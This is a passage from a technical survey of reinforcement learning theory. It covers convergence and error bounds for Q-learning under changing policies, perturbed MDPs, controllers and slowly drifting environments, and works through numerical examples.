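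For a single continuous run, Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, has the sharpest bound. The learner follows a fixed policy, starts from a table of zeros and uses a constant step size. Up to logarithms, the number of steps it needs is

1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁴ξ²) + t_hit

The first term is the simulator result with 1/μ_min in place of the number of state-action pairs. The second, t_hit, is the largest expected number of steps from one pair to another when the run is played backward. Li and colleagues had t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ)) in its place, where t_mix is the mixing time, and the difference can be large. Peng's example is a learner that nearly always alternates between two states, with two identical actions in each. The closer it comes to perfect alternation, the longer its starting state helps predict its current state, so the mixing time grows without limit. But it still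 visits each of the four pairs a quarter of the time, and t_hit stays at 4.

Peng also gives lower bounds that match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors for certain classes of worlds with long runs. The lower bound for waiting time holds because no step size can correct an entry that the learner has not visited yet.

The constants in Peng's theorem make learning very slow. The theorem sets the step size at ξ²(1−γ)³/4096, divided by a logarithm. For the two-route world with random picks, γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and 95% confidence, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁹. At that step size, the learner takes about 6 billion steps to reduce its error from 10 to 1, compared with about 90 steps at α = 0.5.

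### When the policy changes as the learner learns

Most of these results assume that the learner's behaviour never changes, which excludes nearly everyone who uses Q-learning in practice. Nanda and Chen allow the policy to depend on the current table. As before, their learner picks at random with probability ε and otherwise makes a softened greedy choice. The step size α is constant, no reward exceeds 1 in size, and the starting table has no entry larger than 1/(1−γ) in size. After k steps,

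E‖Q_k − Q*‖² ≤ 3‖Q₀ − Q*‖² (1 − αc₁)^k + c₂α + c₃α² log⁴(c₄/α)

The first term is what remains of the starting table's error, and the other two are the noise floor. For small α the term c₂α dominates, so the bound on the squared error is of order α, as in the coin-toss example. The constant c₁ sets the speed of forgetting:

c₁ = ½ (ε/m)^ℓ μ_b δ_b (1−γ)

Most of the quantities in the convergence bound describe the world through a reference policy that can reach any state from any other. The learner never has to follow this policy.

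- ε/m, with m the number of actions, is the smallest chance that the learner ever gives any action.
- ℓ is a number of steps after which the reference policy could be in any state, wherever it started. (To rule out problems with alternation, the definition uses a lazy copy of the policy that stays put half the time.)
- δ_b is the smallest chance of being in any particular state after those ℓ steps.
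- μ_b is the share of its time that the reference policy spends in its least visited state.
- 1−γ is there for the same reason as in the one-state world.

Weak exploration slows convergence so much because of the exponent ℓ. Suppose a corridor has eleven rooms, and one action moves the learner a step forward while the other returns it to the first room. As long as returning has the higher value in the table, the learner reaches the last room only if it picks "forward" at random ten times in a row. With ε = 0.1, each such pick has a chance of 0.05, or barely more if the greedy choice is only slightly softened. The average wait is then about 20^10, or 10 trillion steps, and until then the entries for the last room keep their starting values. Here ℓ = 10, so the power in c₁ reflects a real delay. Doubling ε makes c₁ 1,024 times larger, but the learner then makes twice as many random picks for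 as long as it runs.

In a corridor where going forward has the highest value in the table, the learner reaches the last room quickly with any ε. The bound assumes the worse case because it uses only the fact that the learner picks each action with probability at least ε/m.

The noise constants suffer even more from weak exploration. Up to an unspecified numerical factor,

c₂ = (ℓ+1) log(number of pairs) / ((ε/m)^(3ℓ+1) π_b μ_b³ δ_b³ (1−γ)⁴)

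where π_b is the smallest chance that the reference policy gives any action. The constant c₃ has the same ingredients raised to higher powers, and it also grows as the softened choice gets closer to a greedy one. c₄ matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. In the two-route world with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and with the numerical factor set to 1, c₂ is about 4.4 billion. The term c₂α is then larger than the squared error of a table of zeros, which is 100, unless α is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The true noise floor in that world is zero. So the form of Nanda and Chen's bound is informative, but its numbers say almost nothing about how large the lasting error will be.

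Even the simpler forgetting rates in this literature are pessimistic. For a constant step size, a fixed policy and independent samples, the usual analysis multiplies the error by 1 − αμ_min(1−γ) at each step. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) shows that this factor is an upper limit on the true worst-case factor, and gives a way to compute the true one. The two factors are equal in the two-route world, but even the true worst case is too pessimistic there. Suppose the learner goes right on 5% of its steps and γ = 0.9. The worst-case factor is 1 − 0.005α, which would apply if the right-hand route kept the larger entry and the learner had to correct it from rare visits. Once the left-hand route has the larger entry, the learner corrects that entry on 95% of its steps, and the error in the right-hand entry then shrinks with a factor of 1 − 0.05α per step, ten times faster than in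 the worst case.

Most of these results do not cover the plain ε-greedy rule. Lee (2022), in *Final Iteration Convergence Bound of Q-Learning*, excludes it because its choices depend on the current table. Nanda and Chen need the softened choice because a greedy one can switch abruptly after a tiny change in the table, and they knew of no finite-time analysis of ε-greedy learning. However, Qu and Wierman's general theorem seems to cover some cases. It requires only that every state-action pair has at least a fixed chance of being updated a fixed number of steps later, whatever has happened so far, and they remark that the policy need not be stationary. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 in the two-route world meets this requirement because it takes each route with a probability of at least 0.05 on every step.

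### What the learner would have to know

To use the step sizes in these theorems, a learner would need facts about its world that it usually lacks. Qu and Wierman's rule requires μ_min and the mixing time. The single-run theorem of Li and colleagues sets α in proportion to 1/((1−γ)Tμ_min), where T is the total number of steps, so the learner must also know in advance when it will stop. Peng's first theorem uses μ_min, the target accuracy and the desired confidence. Nanda and Chen's theorem allows a wide range of step sizes, but working out its guarantee requires ℓ, μ_b and δ_b, which depend on the transition probabilities that Q-learning is meant to work without knowing.

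Counting visits can replace some of this knowledge. If each state-action pair has its own step size based on its own visits, rarely visited pairs automatically keep larger steps. Qu and Wierman compare their factor of 1/μ_min to this common practice.

Peng goes further with a rule that needs only γ, the size of the table and the total number of steps. The learner counts visits during the first half of its run and sets a constant step size from the lowest count. It then learns during the second half, starting from a table of zeros. Up to logarithmic factors, this achieves the same rate as the version that is given every quantity it needs in advance. The counts must still be valid in the second half, which they are if the world and the policy stay fixed.

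In practice, the visit counts would rarely affect the step size. The rule caps α at 1−γ, and its constants are so large that in the two-route world with γ = 0.9, α stays at the cap of 0.1 until the less visited route has had about 1.3 billion visits.

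## Worlds that stay close to a fixed one

All the results so far assume that R and P never change. One way to relax this assumption is to let them change at every step, as long as the resulting MDP stays within a small distance of one fixed MDP, called the base MDP.

*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) uses a factory as an example. The workers' fatigue and mood and the quality of the materials affect how long each task takes, but a model of the factory usually leaves them out, like the season in the delivery example. Adding them to the state would probably make the problem too large to solve.

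Szita, Takács and Lőrincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, treat the case where only the transitions vary. Write P for the base transitions and P_t for those at time t. In the basic definition, from the paper's section *MDPs in Varying Environments*, a world is an ε-MDP if at every time and for every pair (s,a)

Σ_s′ |P_t(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| ≤ ε

This ε is unrelated to the exploration rate in the ε-greedy rule. If a probability of 0.005 moves from one next state to another, two terms of the sum change by 0.005 each, so the summed difference is 0.01.

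Csáji and Monostori's (ε,δ)-MDPs also let the average reward of each state-action pair differ from its base value by up to δ. Both bounds need to hold only eventually, so finitely many larger deviations don't violate them.

Any changing world with bounded rewards fits this definition if ε and δ are large enough. The summed difference in transition probabilities cannot exceed 2, so ε = 2 allows any transitions. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly it weakens as ε and δ grow.

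### How far the correct values move

Take two worlds with the same states, actions and γ, and write Q₁* and Q₂* for their correct tables. If only the rewards differ, by at most δ, Csáji and Monostori prove that

‖Q₁* − Q₂*‖ ≤ δ/(1−γ)

If only the transitions differ, by a summed difference of at most ε, and no reward is larger than R_max in size, then

‖Q₁* − Q₂*‖ ≤ γεR_max/(1−γ)²

Both bounds follow from one short argument. Let T₁ and T₂ be the two worlds' Bellman operators. Each leaves its own Q* unchanged, so

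Q₁* − Q₂* = (T₁Q₁* − T₂Q₁*) + (T₂Q₁* − T₂Q₂*)

The second bracket is at most γ‖Q₁* − Q₂*‖ by the contraction. The first bracket compares one step of lookahead in the two worlds, starting from the same table. It is at most δ if the rewards differ. If the transitions differ, it is at most γε times the largest value in the table, which is at most R_max/(1−γ). Collecting the terms in ‖Q₁* − Q₂*‖ and dividing by 1−γ gives both results.

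The reward bound is exact in the two-route world. If both routes pay 0.1 more, both Q-values rise by 1, which is 0.1/(1−0.9).

To illustrate the transition bound, we can add a breakdown state, with no reward and no way out, to the two-route world. In the base MDP the learner never breaks down. If every trip instead has a 0.5% chance of ending in a breakdown, the summed difference is 0.01. Going left is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.995) ≈ 9.57 instead of 10, a fall of 0.43. The bound is 0.9, about twice as large as necessary, because it multiplies the largest value by the whole summed difference, although only half that much probability has moved.

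An earlier bound by Kalmár and colleagues used the largest change in any single transition probability, multiplied by the number of states. Csáji and Monostori compare the two bounds for a case where an action that always led to one state now always leads to another. The summed difference used in the newer bound is 2, while the older measure equals the number of states, so in a world with 1,000 states the newer bound is 500 times smaller.

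Values are much more sensitive to the discount factor. Changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in the two-route world raises Q*(left) from 10 to 100. Csáji and Monostori show that some change in rewards would have the same effect on the optimal values, so their definition of a changing world keeps γ fixed.

When rewards and transitions both change, the two bounds add up to

d = γεR_max/(1−γ)² + δ/(1−γ)

where R_max now refers to the base MDP. Csáji and Monostori note that the same estimates hold for the value of any fixed policy. This limits the loss for a learner that keeps its old policy after a change. If the policy was optimal before, its value falls by at most d, while the best achievable value rises by at most d, so the loss is at most 2d. For γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1.8. Csáji and Monostori's own corollary gives 18d, or 16.2, because it uses the general bound on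 the loss from errors in a table. No policy can lose more than 10 in this world, so their figure is no constraint.

### Where Q-learning ends up

Csáji and Monostori's theorem for Q-learning assumes that the step sizes for every pair satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions and that the noise has bounded variance. (They write α for the discount factor and γ for the step size, and minimise costs, so the formulas here are conversions.) From any starting table, with probability 1,

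limsup ‖Q_t − Q*‖ ≤ κ, where κ = 4d/(1−γ)

Q_t is the learner's table at time t and Q* is the correct table for the base MDP. The limsup means that for any positive margin, the error eventually drops below κ plus that margin and stays there. With d written out,

κ = 4γεR_max/(1−γ)³ + 4δ/(1−γ)²

If ε and δ are zero, so is κ, and the theorem reduces to ordinary convergence.

The proof starts with an imaginary learner that uses the base Q* in its targets instead of its own table. At time t its average target is T_tQ*, where T_t is the current world's Bellman operator. The current world's correct table, Q_t*, is eventually within d of Q*, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. By the contraction, T_tQ* is within γd of Q_t*, and therefore within 2d of Q*. The Robbins–Monro step sizes average out the noise, so the imaginary learner's table ends within 2d of Q*.

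A real learner can build its targets only from its own table. A general theorem of Szita and colleagues states that if the imaginary learner ends within a distance x of Q*, the real one ends within 2x/(1−γ) of it. Setting x = 2d gives κ.

The first step of Csáji and Monostori's printed proof has a small mistake. It compares each target with the largest entry of Q*, which doesn't bound the error in the smaller entries. Comparing each target with the corresponding entry of Q*, as above, fixes the proof without changing the result.

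The guarantee concerns the base MDP, which may never match the world. The learner's table can differ from the currently correct one by as much as κ + d.

### How small the change has to be

If γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the transitions shift by ε = 0.01 with δ = 0, then d = 0.9 and κ = 36. But every correct value lies between 0 and 10, so without any learning, a table of zeros is within 10 of Q* and a table of 5s is within 5.

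κ is below 10 only if ε is below 0.0028, which means that at most about one transition in 720 can go somewhere different. Improving on the table of 5s requires halving these limits. If only the rewards vary, κ = 400δ, so κ is below 10 only if δ is below 0.025.

The guarantee for policies requires even smaller changes. A greedy policy can lose up to 20 times the error in its table, and no policy can lose more than 10, so the guarantee is informative only if κ is below 0.5. That requires ε below 0.00014, or one transition in 14,400. With γ = 0.99, even the guarantee for values is uninformative unless ε is below 0.000025.

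To guarantee errors below 0.25, which are small enough for the optimal policy in the two-route world, κ allows the rewards to vary by at most 0.000625. Yet left remains the better route at every moment as long as neither reward moves by as much as 0.25, a change 400 times as large. (This comparison concerns the world's best route; a learner could still misrank the routes for a while if it updates one entry much more often than the other.)

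### A tighter bound

Much of κ comes from the way the proof is arranged. It first works out how far Q* moves, which costs a factor of 1/(1−γ), and then treats that movement as an error in the learner's targets, which costs another. The sensitivity argument already contains a more direct measure. One step of lookahead from Q* differs between the current world and the base MDP by at most

δ + γεR_max/(1−γ) = (1−γ)d

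This fits directly into Tsitsiklis's argument for a fixed world. If every error is eventually at most D, the average target is within γD + (1−γ)d of the correct value. Once the noise has averaged out, every entry is also within that distance, up to a small margin. If D is larger than d, this new bound is smaller than D, and repeating the argument brings it down to d. So with bounded rewards and the same step sizes, Q-learning ends within d of the base Q*. For γ = 0.9, d is a fortieth of κ.

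Szita and colleagues had already proved a better bound than κ for changes in transitions alone. Their section *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* works with M, the difference between the largest and smallest entries of Q*, and shows that the final error is at most

2γMε/(1−γ)

The proof draws one next state from P and one from P_t. An appendix, *Sampling from Near-identical Distributions*, shows how to pair the draws so that they differ with probability at most ε. The change causes no error in the target when the draws agree and an error of at most γM when they differ, so the average error is at most γMε. The general theorem multiplies this bound by 2/(1−γ).

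The table below compares the bounds for γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, M = 10 and δ = 0. Its last two columns give the largest ε for which each guarantee improves on the trivial limit of 10.

| Bound on the final error | Error allowed at ε = 0.01 | Largest ε for values | Largest ε for policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csáji and Monostori: 4d/(1−γ) | 36 | 0.0028 | 0.00014 |
| Szita and colleagues: 2γMε/(1−γ) | 1.8 | 0.056 | 0.0028 |
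| Direct argument: d | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.0056 |

A recent result for a related problem also has the milder dependence on γ. In *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, Shen and Jaillet (2026) study a learner that sets hotel prices. Guests may cancel or change their bookings up to 14 days later, so a fixed model of customer behaviour fills in the part of the reward that is still unknown. They prove that if the model has a lasting error of size ε, the Q-table ends within a constant times ε/(1−γ) of Q*. Their ε measures the model's error rather than a summed difference in transitions. But a lasting error in the targets has the same effect whether it comes from a model or from a changing world.

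Small, permanent variation therefore does less damage than κ suggests. But the tighter bound is still a worst case, and for policies it guarantees nothing once about 1 in 360 transitions changes.

### Leaving the range of the fixed points

Csáji and Monostori show that if the world keeps switching between two MDPs, contraction alone does not ensure that the estimates will end up somewhere between the two sets of correct values.

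Their example has a single number as its estimate and two maps, one with its fixed point at 1 and the other with its fixed point at −1. Each map is a contraction with factor 0.9 and moves the estimate to 0.9 times its previous distance from the map's fixed point. The new estimate is always on the side of that fixed point away from the other one, so an estimate that starts on the side facing the other one crosses the fixed point.

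The estimate starts at 0, and the two maps act on it in turn. The first map's fixed point is at 1, a distance of 1 away, so the estimate moves to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. It is now 2.9 from the second map's fixed point at −1, and that map moves it to −1 − 2.61 = −3.61. The next value is 5.149. Each map brings the estimate closer to its own fixed point but further from the other one. The values alternate in sign and approach 19 and −19, where the estimate is 20 from the next fixed point and the map moves it to 18 beyond that point. Csáji and Monostori prove that the estimate stays bounded. Their bound on its distance from the nearer fixed point is 36, twice the distance it approaches in this example.

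These jumps use a step size of 1. With step sizes that shrink to zero, this particular example is harmless, because both maps push the estimate down whenever it is above 1, and small steps cannot carry it far past the other side. Csáji and Monostori also simulated noisy updates with maps that don't overshoot, and the estimates stayed close to the fixed points whether two or six of them alternated.

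Bellman operators cannot flip an estimate in this way, because raising the entries of a table never lowers the result. But a changing world can still push Q-learning's estimates outside the range of the correct values, even with small step sizes. Suppose a learner alternates between two rooms, with only one action available in each. One room gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the rooms swap rewards after every step. With γ = 0.9, if the rewards stopped swapping, the correct values would be about 5.26 for the room with the reward and 4.74 for the other. But if the learner starts in the room with the reward, it receives 1 at every step, and both entries converge to 10. If it starts in the other room, it receives 0 at every step, and both entries converge to 0.

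If the base MDP is the average of the two worlds, each room gives a reward of 0.5 and each correct value is 5. Then δ = 0.5 and d = 5. Either way, the final error is exactly 5, so no general bound smaller than d is possible. (κ would be 200.) The table gives the correct value of the learner's future rewards, because a reward of 1 on every step is worth 10. Its values are wrong only for the base MDP, which does not include the timing that links the learner's moves to the changes in the world.

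### What a controller can absorb

Szita and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their abstract, that one of their methods allows near-optimal performance even under "considerable and sudden changes" in the environment. This is compatible with a theorem that requires small changes because the method puts a controller between the learner and the physical world.

The method is event-learning. Instead of choosing a physical action, the learner chooses which state it wants to reach next, and the controller works out how to get there. Write y for the desired state and π_t(u|s,y) for the probability that the controller issues command u. The learner's transition probabilities are then

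p_t(s′|s,y) = Σ_u π_t(u|s,y) P(s′|s,u)

In the paper's section *Formalizing Event-Learning in the Generalized ε-MDP Framework*, the controller counts as part of the learner's environment. A large change in P can leave p_t almost the same if the controller changes its commands to compensate.

Suppose a robot pushes a cart to the next cell, and a push with a fixed force succeeds 90% of the time. If the load doubles, the same push might succeed only 30% of the time. For a learner whose action is "push with this force", the summed difference in transition probabilities is 1.2. The same doubling produces a summed difference of only 0.02 if the learner's action is "get to the next cell" and the controller pushes harder until it succeeds 89% of the time.

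Szita and colleagues use the static and dynamic state (SDS) controller, which starts from an approximate model of the command needed for a desired movement. At each step, it compares the model's command for the desired next state with the model's command for the state actually reached. It sums these differences over time, multiplies the sum by a gain Λ, and adds the result to its next command. If a heavier object moves too little, the differences accumulate and the controller pushes harder. Under mild conditions on the model, the lasting error is at most a constant divided by Λ. In the section *Event-Learning with the SDS Controller*, they conclude that if small changes in the commands cause only small changes in the transitions, the controller and its environment together form an ε-MDP when the gain is large enough and the time steps are small enough.

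The proof, in the appendix *Event-learning with a background controller can be formulated as an ε-MDP*, keeps the physical transition function P fixed and limits only the variation in the controller's commands. It does not cover a sudden change in mass unless we also assume that the controller compensates well enough to bring the learner's transitions back near the base MDP. Szita and colleagues cite other work for the controller's robustness to such changes. The transitions may be further from the base MDP while the controller adapts, but the limit in their generalised definition, in the section *Generalized ε-MDPs*, has to hold only eventually.

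They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with two links (section *Computational Demonstrations*). A motor turns a horizontal link, from which a second link of 0.43 kg hangs. The task is to swing the second link upright and balance it for 10 seconds, all within 60 seconds. The learner is penalised whenever the pendulum is outside the goal region, and receives a larger penalty and a restart if a link moves too fast. It sees only which of 1,344 cells the pendulum's angles and speeds fall into. They first built the approximate model by trying two torques at random, and then learned the values.

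To test robustness, Szita and colleagues trained event-learning and Sarsa with the normal mass, switched learning off, and then changed the mass of the second link. Sarsa's performance dropped sharply once the link was about 0.1 kg heavier, an increase of roughly 25%. Event-learning with the SDS controller began to deteriorate only when the mass had about doubled.

This is good evidence that the controller made the old policy more robust, but it cannot be evidence that Q-learning recovers from sudden change, because learning was switched off and the learner's table did not change. The controller could also apply a wider variety of torques than the two base actions, which may account for some of its advantage over Sarsa.

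The experiment does not directly test the convergence theorem either. Training used a constant step size of 0.02, which violates the Robbins–Monro conditions, and the simulated time steps didn't meet the theorem's requirements. With the experiment's γ of 0.95, Szita and colleagues' bound on the final error is 38Mε. This bound is smaller than M, the spread of the correct values, only if ε is below about 0.026, and ε can't be worked out from the time taken to balance a pendulum.

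A controller can compensate for changes in how to reach a state, but not for changes in which state is worth reaching. If the reward for the right-hand route in the two-route world rises from 0.5 to 2, the transitions stay the same and a perfect controller will still take the learner down whichever route it chooses. But the old policy now gets half the reward it could.

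## Worlds that drift slowly without limit

The bounds around a base MDP allow a world to change forever, as long as it stays close to the base. Many real worlds instead drift gradually away from where they began and have no base to return to, as when machines wear out or cities grow around their roads. The bounds d and κ don't help in these cases, because ε and δ have to cover the whole distance the world travels, however slowly it changes.

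Szita and colleagues raise the case of unlimited slow drift at the end of their work on ε-MDPs. They expect an algorithm that suits a fixed world to be able to follow a near-optimal policy through any amount of drift, if the drift is slow enough. But they call a rigorous proof "not entirely straightforward", because it must account for how fast the algorithm converges. A theorem that guarantees only eventual convergence doesn't give a rate to compare with the speed of the drift.

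The learner now aims to track Q_t*, the correct table for the world as it is at time t, rather than converge to a single table. Tracking means keeping the learner's table within a bounded distance of Q_t*. Even perfect tracking would not anticipate future changes, because Q_t* does not account for the direction of the drift.

### Why shrinking step sizes fall behind

Take the world with one state and one action, with γ = 0.9, and let its reward rise by 0.00001 on every visit. The correct value then rises by v = 0.0001 per visit. An update shrinks the old error e just as in a fixed world, but the target also moves:

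e ← (1 − α(1−γ)) e − v

With a constant α, the estimate eventually lags below the target by v/(α(1−γ)), the distance at which the shrinking of the error cancels the new movement. This lag grows without limit as α goes to zero.

The table below shows the lag after a million visits for a learner that starts with the correct value and faces no noise. By then the correct value has risen by 100.

| Step size on the n-th visit | Lag after a million visits |
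|---|---|
| 1/n | 91 |
| 1/n^0.8 | 41 |
| 1/(1 + 0.1n) | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |

All three shrinking step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. The rescaled one, 1/(1 + 0.1n), did very well in a fixed world, but it gives equal weight to every reward since the start, so its estimate always ends up behind the true value by about half the distance that value has drifted.

A lag affects behaviour only if it changes which action looks best. Suppose the reward for the right-hand route in the two-route world starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.00001 per step, overtaking the left-hand route's after 50,000 steps. The learner starts with a correct table and explores with ε = 0.1. With α = 0.1, its entry for right lags by about 0.002, and it switches routes about 200 steps late. With α = 1/n, where n counts the visits to each pair, the entry for right is 9 plus the average of all that route's rewards so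 far. That average doesn't reach 1 until the current reward is 1.5, so the learner switches 50,000 steps late. During the delay, it earns about 11,000 less reward than an ε-greedy learner that always ranks the routes correctly.

Kumar, Borkar and Shetty (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents*, explain that shrinking step sizes keep slowing the algorithm down until it is slower than its target. They also rule out averaging the past estimates, a common way to reduce noise in a fixed world, because a running average also has step sizes that shrink like 1/n. Frequent restarts or adaptive step sizes could work, but they need extra logic, which is a drawback when the algorithm is built into hardware.

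### The price of a constant step size

A constant step size keeps the learner responsive, but noise leaves some error that never dies out, even in a fixed world. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) describes the Q-table's long-run behaviour by a stationary distribution rather than a single limit.

In the one-state world with reward noise of variance σ², the noise floor has a variance of about ασ²/(2(1−γ)). Drift adds the square of the lag:

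mean squared error ≈ v²/(α²(1−γ)²) + ασ²/(2(1−γ))

A larger α reduces the lag and increases the noise. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to α is zero:

2v²/(α³(1−γ)²) = σ²/(2(1−γ)), which gives α = (4v²/(σ²(1−γ)))^(1/3)

With γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and v = 0.0001, the best step size is about 0.007.

| Constant α | Lag | Standard deviation of the noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
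| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.0074 (best) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

At the best step size α, the learner's value is about 1,360 visits out of date. The typical error at the best α is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate v, so drift that is a thousand times slower makes the error only ten times smaller.

A higher discount factor calls for a larger step size when the drift in the reward stays the same. If ρ is that drift, then v = ρ/(1−γ), and the best α satisfies α(1−γ) = (4ρ²/σ²)^(1/3), where the right side doesn't depend on γ. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the best α rises tenfold, to 0.074. The typical error and the values themselves also rise tenfold, so the relative error stays the same. With the old step size, the lag would rise a hundredfold, to about 14.

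Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves a general version of this trade-off for updates without a maximum. His bound adds up the expected squared errors over T steps. In the notation used here, it is

e₁²/(α(1−γ)) + ατσ²T/((1−γ)(2−α(1−γ))) + W/(α²(1−γ)²)

where e₁ is the starting error, W is the sum of the squared movements of the target, and τ measures how strongly the noise persists from one step to the next. If the noise is independent, τ is 1, and the last two terms divided by T match the one-state formula almost exactly. To choose a step size, Khodadadian rounds the noise term up, which puts a 2 in place of the 4 under the cube root. In the example this gives α = 0.0058 and an error only 3% larger.

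Persistent noise is harder to average out because successive samples have similar errors, as when bad weather delays deliveries for several days in a row. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5 and halves with each further step, τ is 3, and the tuned bound on the typical error rises by a factor of about 1.4.

Because W sums squared movements, a jump adds far more to it than slow drift over the same distance. A target that moves by 10 over 100,000 equal steps adds 0.001 to W, while the same movement in one jump adds 100. The bound is much too high for a jump. With the best α from the example, it allows a total squared error of about 180 million after a jump of 10, but the actual total, excluding noise, is about 68,000.

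Khodadadian also shows that no method can improve the rate in a one-state model with independent Gaussian noise, even one that sees all the observations, including future ones, before it estimates anything. This holds over a range of W that includes the example for runs longer than about 5,400 visits. The constants in the upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the result establishes how the error scales but not its size. It also describes the worst case over all paths with the same W. A learner that knew the drift was a straight line could extrapolate and do better.

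A learner rarely knows v or σ. Khodadadian proposes running several trackers with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and giving more weight to those with better records. For a million steps, this takes 21 trackers. If the correct values lie between 0 and 10, the total expected squared error exceeds that of the best tracker by at most about 610, or 0.0006 per step. But to score the trackers, the method needs an extra, unbiased observation of the current correct value at every step. For the value of a fixed policy, a simulator can provide one under suitable conditions. For Q*, the obvious way to get one is to follow the optimal policy, which the learner is still trying to find.

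### How slow is slow enough

Whether a world drifts slowly depends on how far the target moves in the time the learner needs to correct an error, which is about 1/(α(1−γ)) visits in the one-state world. Engineers call it time-scale separation when the learner corrects errors much faster than drift creates them. Raising α widens the separation but increases noise.

The learner corrects an entry only when it visits that pair, so more drift builds up between corrections when visits are rare. *V-SHARE* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, the average update shrinks errors at a rate set by μ_min(1−γ) instead of 1−γ, where μ_min is the least-visited pair's share of steps. In the two-route world with ε = 0.1, μ_min is 5%, so the worst-case lag for a given drift per step is 20 times what it would be with a visit on every step.

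Fading exploration prevents the learner from tracking the drift, even if α stays constant. A GLIE learner visits the route that looks worse infinitely often, but the gaps between visits grow without limit, and the route can change by any amount in a long enough gap. To track a world that keeps drifting, the learner has to keep both its step size and its exploration from shrinking to zero.

The speed of Q_t* also depends on what is changing. *Tracking Drift* (2026) applies the sensitivity argument for two nearby worlds to two successive moments of one world. Between those moments, Q_t* moves by at most 1/(1−γ) times the change in one step of lookahead. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, suppose one transition in 10,000 goes somewhere new at each step. Q_t* can then move by up to 0.009 per step, 90 times as fast as in the one-state example.

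The formula for the lag survives Q-learning's maximum, at least without noise. If the learner updates every entry in each round, and no entry of Q_t* moves by more than v, then the contraction gives

new largest error ≤ (1 − α(1−γ)) × old largest error + v

so the lag of the whole table is eventually at most v/(α(1−γ)), up to any small margin. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a tracking result of this kind for exact updates with α = 1, which covers any drifting sequence of maps that contract by γ.

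Noise is harder to analyze when the update takes a maximum, because taking the larger of two noisy entries produces overestimates that can raise values across the whole table. The variance formula from the one-state world leaves out this bias.

### Theorems for drift that dies away

Shrinking step sizes can track a moving target if the target's movement shrinks even faster. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2003) prove this in *Linear stochastic approximation driven by slowly varying Markov chains* for linear updates, which lack the maximum in Q-learning's update. Let α_n be the step size and b_n the scale of the world's change at step n. Their main condition is that the sum of (b_n/α_n)^k is finite for some positive k. The tracking error then converges to zero with probability 1. For example, α_n = 1/n^0.8 and b_n = 1/n meet this condition because their ratio is n^−0.2, so the sum is finite for any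 k above 5. The changes 1/n add up to infinity, so the target can still travel any distance, though it moves more and more slowly.

Few worlds change more and more slowly, as this assumption requires. Konda and Tsitsiklis call it "too restrictive and unnatural" when the change comes from outside. They intended it for a program that evaluates its own policy while deliberately changing that policy more and more slowly.

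Related theory covers two coupled updates, one slower than the other. Chandak, Haque and Bambos (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions*, extend it to the kind of distance that Bellman operators contract. The mean squared error falls like 1/n^(2/3), or like 1/n in a special case where the slower update has no noise. However, the slower quantity is part of the algorithm and settles along with the faster one, while a drifting world may never settle.

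The closest result for Q-learning itself is in Walton (2020), *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning*. Physicists call a process adiabatic if conditions change so slowly that the system stays close to its equilibrium. Here the equilibrium is the long-run share of time the learner spends on each pair. Walton proves that if the transition probabilities change by less and less at each step, and the chain keeps mixing well enough, the chances of being at each pair stay close to the equilibrium for the current probabilities, even if those probabilities never converge.

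His theorem for Q-learning uses three rates. The step size at time t is proportional to 1/t^a, the transition probabilities change by at most a constant times 1/t^p, and the equilibrium share of the least visited pair is at least a constant times 1/t^m. Leaving out constants, the error at time T is at most of order

1/T^(p−a−m) + √(log T)/T^((a−3m)/2)

up to further logarithmic factors. The first term is the lag and the second is the noise. Both go to zero if p > a + m and a > 3m.

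If visits don't become rarer (m = 0) and a = 0.5, the changes must shrink faster than 1/√t. With p = 0.75, both terms fall like T^−0.25 apart from logarithmic factors, the same rate the bound gives for a fixed world. Changes of size 1/t^0.75 add up to about 123 over the first million steps. On Walton's scale, two worlds can differ by at most 1, so this world could swing between opposite extremes more than 100 times while the learner kept tracking it. The theorem does not cover a world that drifts at a constant speed (p = 0).

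Walton wrote the theorem for a changing training policy. In Q-learning, changing the policy alone does not change Q*; it affects only which entries the learner updates. But his transition probabilities describe moves from one state-action pair to the next, so the formal statement also covers drift in the world's own transitions, with fixed rewards. The changes in transition probabilities must be independent of the learning, which excludes an ε-greedy learner that chooses actions from its current table.

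The printed bound also contains an error. The last step of the proof drops a factor smaller than 1, which includes 1−γ, from a negative exponent, so the term for the starting table fades too quickly. Restoring the factor slows the fading but leaves the two rates above unchanged.

Shen and Jaillet's more recent theorem covers Q-learning in a changing environment, but it requires the environment's deviation from one fixed MDP to shrink, so Q-learning still has a fixed target table.

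### Theorems for drift that continues

Kumar and colleagues allow the target to keep moving at a steady speed. Their bound holds at every step from the start, not just over a limited run or in the long-run limit. It limits the root-mean-square distance from the target to the sum of

- a constant times s/β, where s is the target's speed divided by the step size, and β is the rate at which small errors die away
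- a noise term, which for small α is of order D^2.5 √α, where D is the number of entries
- the effect of the starting error, which fades exponentially
- a term for any lasting numerical error in the updates.

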